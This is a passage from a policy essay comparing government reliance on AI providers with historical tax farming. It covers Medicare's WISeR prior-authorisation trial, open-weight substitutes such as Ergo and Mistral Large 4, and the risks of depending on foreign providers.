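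Jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading AI lab, had argued against a forced takeover earlier in the year in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* The piece imagines a scenario in which the government compels Anthropic to retrain Claude without its restrictions. Senior researchers leave, work slows, and investors stop funding a company that the state might seize. The government then has to guarantee the company's debts because the company's failure would hurt the large cloud companies, and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind its rivals.

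The scenario is a thought experiment, but its claim about staff is plausible. The junior staff the English crown took over from its customs farmers had few other employers for their skills, but an AI researcher in California can join a competitor within weeks. According to jhallard, Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars and still did not catch up with the leading labs. Money alone may therefore not be enough to rebuild a good team.

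This objection is weaker against Schneier and Sanders's plan, because the government would take over companies that had already failed and whose staff might welcome a secure job. The plan's proposed pay would still drive many researchers away if any private lab were hiring. Commenters on Schneier's blog also worried that the current administration would use public AI labs for authoritarian control. Congressional oversight would guard against this only if Congress were willing to resist the president.

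Schneier and Sanders's economic argument also weakens the case for part of their remedy. If free models are only a few months behind the best ones, a government could run one on its own machines and hire some of a failed lab's engineers to maintain it, without taking over the company.

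## Where the comparison fails

A French minister who dismissed the General Farmers had to repay what they had lent the king, whereas a government that drops an AI provider usually just stops paying it. The table lists this and five other differences in rough order of importance, with the effect of each on the four mechanisms.

| How AI contracts differ from tax farms | Information asymmetry | Lock-in | Political capture | Reclaiming |
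|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state pays the provider and usually owes it no loans | Unchanged | Much weaker | Weaker | Easier |
| Agencies can run open-weight models | Slightly weaker | Weaker | Unchanged | Easier |
| A provider that leaves keeps its model | Unchanged | Stronger | Unchanged | Harder |
| One provider may serve many ministries, often from abroad | Mixed | Stronger | Stronger | Harder |
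| Officials may still decide each case | Slightly weaker | Weaker | Unchanged | Easier |
| AI may help the state supervise its own staff | Weaker | Weaker | Unchanged | Easier |

### The state pays the provider

AI providers do not keep tax revenue, and they usually have not lent the state money. The main cause of lock-in in France, the state's reliance on tax farmers for loans, is therefore usually absent. A government that borrows from bond markets has no financial reason to prefer one large AI provider to several competing ones, and its ministers do not have to please a provider to cover next month's spending.

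An agency can know as little about the AI service it is buying as a king knew about the tax rights he was leasing out, but the contractor has different things to hide. A tax farmer gained by taking too much from taxpayers, while an AI provider on a fixed fee gains by doing too little work, for example by using a cheaper model.

### Contracts paid by results

A government can bring back some of the tax farmer's incentives by paying a provider for results. Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, does this in the programme that critics compared to a bounty. The programme, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is a six-year trial that began in six states in January 2026. Private technology companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine, meet Medicare's rules.

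According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays the companies nothing for approving a treatment. If a company refuses a treatment and the refusal stands, CMS pays the company a share of what Medicare would have spent, adjusted for the company's accuracy and speed. Medicare's ordinary claims contractors recover the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

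CMS has tried to discourage bad refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and a company earns only one payment per patient for a given treatment, which it loses if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. Losing the payment is a weak penalty by itself, because the company would have earned nothing by approving the treatment.

Suppose a company is paid $100 per refusal and earns $100,000 from 1,000 correct refusals. It then refuses another 100 requests that it should have approved. If doctors get 20 of these overturned, the company keeps $8,000 from the other 80, before the cost of handling the disputes. But if CMS discovers the pattern in its audits and cuts all of the company's payments by 10 percent, the company earns $97,200, less than the $100,000 it would have earned from correct refusals alone. With a cut of only 5 percent, it would earn $102,600. Whether the company profits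 from bad refusals therefore depends on how many errors CMS finds and how heavily CMS penalises them.

The trial started badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS warned four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable refusals. In February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone.

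The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that the records show widespread delays and refusals, and reports of harm to patients. CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care, and they cover only the first three months. Federal officials say that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

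WISeR gives contractors something like a tax farmer's motive, but they do not lend to the government as tax farmers did. The companies pay for the reviews before they earn anything, but CMS's terms include no advance that the government would have to repay if it ended the trial. Congress could stop WISeR by refusing to fund it. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate voted along party lines in July to reject an attempt to repeal the programme. A House committee had already approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December.

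A contract would be much closer to the French system if the provider paid in advance. Suppose a company gave a health ministry $50 million upfront in return for a share of five years' savings. A minister who wanted to cancel after a year would have to repay most of the money or persuade a rival company to do so. The offer would appeal most to a government short of cash, which would also find the contract hardest to cancel.

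Even without an advance, a government can come to depend on the savings. If it has committed $100 million a year of expected savings to other programmes, ending the contract leaves a gap in the budget. A minister might then tolerate wrongful refusals, much as kings tolerated overcharging as long as tax farmers paid their rent.

### Models that run without their maker

D'Ormesson had no company to replace the General Farmers in 1783, but an agency that loses its AI provider may be able to download a replacement model. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October 2026, and Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December.

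Amazon (2026) compares both with leading closed models. The first two rows of the table come from Amazon's own tests, which use work from across its businesses that it excluded from Ergo's training. The last two come from public tests of professional work.

| Test (higher is better) | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Very long tasks | 20.5 | 7.5 | 60.1 |
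| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| GDPval-AA | 86.2 | 86.7 | 90.8 |

Ergo is close to Opus on professional work, well behind it on coding, and much further behind on very long tasks. It still did better on the coding tasks than the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An agency might therefore lose little by switching to Ergo if it wants help with letters and forms, but it could lose a lot if it wants an agent to rebuild its databases.

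Ergo costs about a tenth as much per coding task as Opus, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon puts Ergo's average at $1.41 per task, so an agency would pay about $141 for 100 tasks with Ergo and $1,410 with Opus, but Ergo would fail about 20 more of them. Opus therefore costs about $63 extra for each failure it avoids. Ergo is cheaper overall if a member of staff can fix a failed task for $30, but not if a failure costs $200 to find and repair.

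A good substitute limits what a provider can charge. Suppose a closed model is worth $10 million a year to an agency, and an open-weight model would be worth $7 million after running costs. The agency should pay the closed provider no more than $3 million. But if the agency lacks the computing power and staff to run the open-weight model, the provider can charge almost $10 million.

An agency would need considerable computing power to run Ergo itself. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it takes up 1,100 gigabytes. An agency using chips with 200 gigabytes of memory would need at least six to load one copy, and more to serve many officials at once. Amazon has also tuned Ergo for its own chips, so it may run more slowly on others.

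Some governments already have suitable computers. Schneier and Sanders write that national computing centres in Germany, Australia, Switzerland, Spain and Singapore let the public run AI models. An agency could rent computers from a cloud company, but it would depend on that company instead.

Someone also has to install the model, keep it secure and connect it to the agency's records. Much of this work would be the same with any model. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, it kept Palantir's Maven system, and a government that downloaded Ergo would still need a similar system.

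An agency that uses an open-weight model is still bound by some of the maker's terms. Ergo's licence lets users run, modify and share the model without a fee, but they must follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. A company that wants to offer Ergo as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. A large contractor might therefore need Amazon's permission to host Ergo for an agency that cannot run it alone. But Amazon cannot disable a downloaded copy, so a licence dispute would probably move more slowly than a cutoff from a hosted service.

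A government that relied on open-weight models would also depend on companies continuing to release them. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 chips. That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $29 million at an invented price of $5 per chip-hour. A large country could afford this, but the figure excludes the cost of researchers, data and failed experiments. Building a model of this quality would be much harder for a government than running one.

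### A model is not a staff of clerks

England's customs commissioners could hire the tax farmers' clerks in 1671, and the clerks brought most of what they knew with them. A government that ends an AI contract loses access to the model unless the contract lets it keep using a copy. Losing the model makes it harder to take the function back than it was in England, even if the agency recovers all its own records.

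A contract could require the provider to deposit a copy of the model with a third party, for the agency to use if the provider fails or stops supplying it. The copy would work at first but go out of date. A customs clerk who changed employers could learn next year's tariff and train a new recruit, but the agency would have to give the deposited model new rules or retrain it, and might not have the staff to do either well.

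When the owner does permit copying, a government can run the same model in a hundred offices within days, which it cannot do with experienced officials. No tax farm offered this advantage. A shortage of trained collectors, like the one that hampered the Ottoman reform of 1840, would matter less if software could do much of the work.

A copied AI model would not have shown Ottoman officials what each village could pay. It also repeats its mistakes wherever it is used. If it misreads a benefit rule, it may do so in every office in the country, whereas a clerk in Bristol who misread the tariff overcharged only the merchants there.

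### Many ministries and foreign providers

France's General Farms served one treasury, but an AI provider may serve the tax office, the health service and the army at once, as well as other governments. Suppose ten ministries each face a 2 percent chance of losing their AI service in a given year. If their providers fail independently, a failure will usually affect one ministry, which can borrow staff from the others. If all ten use the same provider, they face a 2 percent chance of losing the service together, and none would then have staff to lend.

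Scale also gives the provider the kind of influence that Microsoft had over FedRAMP. Buyers get some benefit too, since a ministry that finds a fault can warn the other nine, and all ten can bargain together for better terms. The ministries may learn more about the provider this way, but a hosted provider may also learn more about the government than any single ministry knows.

A provider's location matters mainly when the state wants to take a function back. The king confiscated the property of the tax farmer Feydeau even after Feydeau had fled abroad. If an AI provider's staff, data centres and model weights are all in another country, the government that hired it can seize very little. The provider also has to obey its home government, which may want to decide who gets the technology.

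*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion project. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared at the White House for the launch in January 2025. According to the paper, one of the project's aims is to give US allies access to advanced AI and American chips. An allied government may welcome the offer, but its access then depends on remaining an ally.

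Mistral is pitching its new model, Large 4, to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Mistral trained the model in Europe, and anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. A European agency that runs its own copy avoids a cutoff by an American provider. Large 4's low score on Amazon's coding tasks suggests that the agency might get worse results on complex software work, although the difference may be small for letters and forms.

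### Who makes the decision

Tax farmers assessed people and made them pay, whereas officials who use AI often still sign the decision. The agency then keeps its legal authority, which should make it easier to take the work back. Officials who examine each case properly also keep their skills and notice some of the software's mistakes.

WISeR shows that whoever formally approves a decision may have little control over it. Medicare's regional contractors, which are themselves private insurers, still formally approve or deny each claim. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, finds that the contractors must follow the technology companies' determinations. It concludes that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to those companies.

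The health department had argued that WISeR did not change Medicare's coverage rules or affect anyone's rights. GAO replied that a new decision-maker could change the result even under the same rules, particularly if it used new technology and earned money from refusals. It relied partly on a 1982 court ruling that home health agencies had lost something substantial when they could no longer take their claims directly to the government. GAO also rejected the argument that the programme was voluntary. Doctors in the six states can ask for approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before payment, but they cannot avoid the companies. An earlier GAO report had found that staff manually reviewed less than one percent of Medicare claims.

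GAO was deciding whether CMS should have sent WISeR to Congress, so it considered only what the programme might do. It did not find that the companies were wrongly refusing care.

An agency can lose control of decisions without any such rule. An official who must sign 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The agency could test whether this is enough by planting known errors in the files and counting how many the official catches. If officials catch very few, their review adds little, and the agency should treat the provider as the real decision-maker.

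### Cheaper direct administration

AI might also weaken one of the oldest arguments for contracting out, that officials are expensive to supervise. For instance, software could compare every property valuation with recent sales and flag an inspector whose figures are always low.

Coşgel and Miceli's model gives some idea of what this would be worth. In the earlier example, a tax farm was worth an average of 104 to the ruler before he paid to measure the tax base. Salaried officials left him 100/(1 + s), where s is the cost of supervising each unit of their effort.

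| Supervision cost (s) | Officials leave the ruler | Farming is better if measuring the base costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90.9 | 13.1 |
| 0.05 | 95.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.02 | 98.0 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 4.0 |

Cheaper supervision strengthens the case for direct collection. But AI may also make the tax base cheaper to measure, which would help a ruler set the right rent. If supervision cost 0.02 and measuring the base cost 5, tax farming would still do slightly better than direct collection, at 99 against 98.

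A state that knew the tax base could also tell its own officials when to work harder. At a supervision cost of 0.02, the state would then receive 104/1.02, or about 102, before paying to measure the tax base. A tax farmer would give the state only about 2 more, which seems a poor return for the risks of extortion and dependence, neither of which the model includes.

Technology can also help a government see its own tax base, as Chennai's drone survey did, but many governments would need better records first. Margetts and Dunleavy report that in 2011 ageing computer systems recorded at least £480 billion of the British government's revenue. Such systems had few links to each other and did not produce the kind of data AI needs. A government that hired a provider to connect them might come to depend on that provider for the tool meant to let officials do more themselves.

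### Two other comparisons

The East India Company was a tax farmer only on paper, though it is a tempting alternative comparison because it was a foreign firm that came to govern. In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the right to collect Bengal's revenue in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The Company had defeated the emperor and his allies in battle the year before and kept its own army, so he could not have leased Bengal to a higher bidder.

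Atal and colleagues compare today's technology owners with such companies. They describe a 2021 proposal by Nevada's governor to let technology companies create their own local governments. A company that bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion could have imposed taxes and set up courts. The governor soon backed down after a public outcry. The proposal would have given these companies more power than any of the AI contracts described here, including the power to tax.

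The East India Company is the better comparison for a country that depends on a foreign provider with a powerful government behind it. The British Parliament increasingly controlled the Company from 1773 and transferred its rule in India to the Crown in 1858, though Bengal had chosen neither ruler. The comparison is much less useful when a government buys from firms in its own country. Atal and colleagues point out that technology owners, unlike the colonial companies, have no armies and use the state to get what they want. Taggart and Schindler argue in the same collection that governments are also drawing technology firms into their national security plans, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed a few months later.

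Ordinary IT contracting explains more of what agencies face from day to day than tax farming does. In contracts like HMRC's Aspire, the state paid the supplier, switching was expensive, and agencies lost the staff who understood the systems. These problems can be explained without reference to royal borrowing. Margetts and Dunleavy add that governments now depend on two groups of companies, the older contractors that assemble and run large systems and the Silicon Valley firms that supply technology for them.

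The way the state pays a contractor is a better guide to which comparison to use than the kind of software the contractor supplies. An agency that buys an assistant or a case-sorting system for a fixed price has more to learn from Aspire than from the General Farms. Tax farming is the closer match for WISeR, because its contractors earn money when they decide against a patient, and the government that supervises them saves money too. Older government software applied rules that programmers had written, whereas an AI model may exercise something closer to an official's judgment. That difference is easy to exaggerate, since Horizon used conventional software and still helped to convict innocent people.
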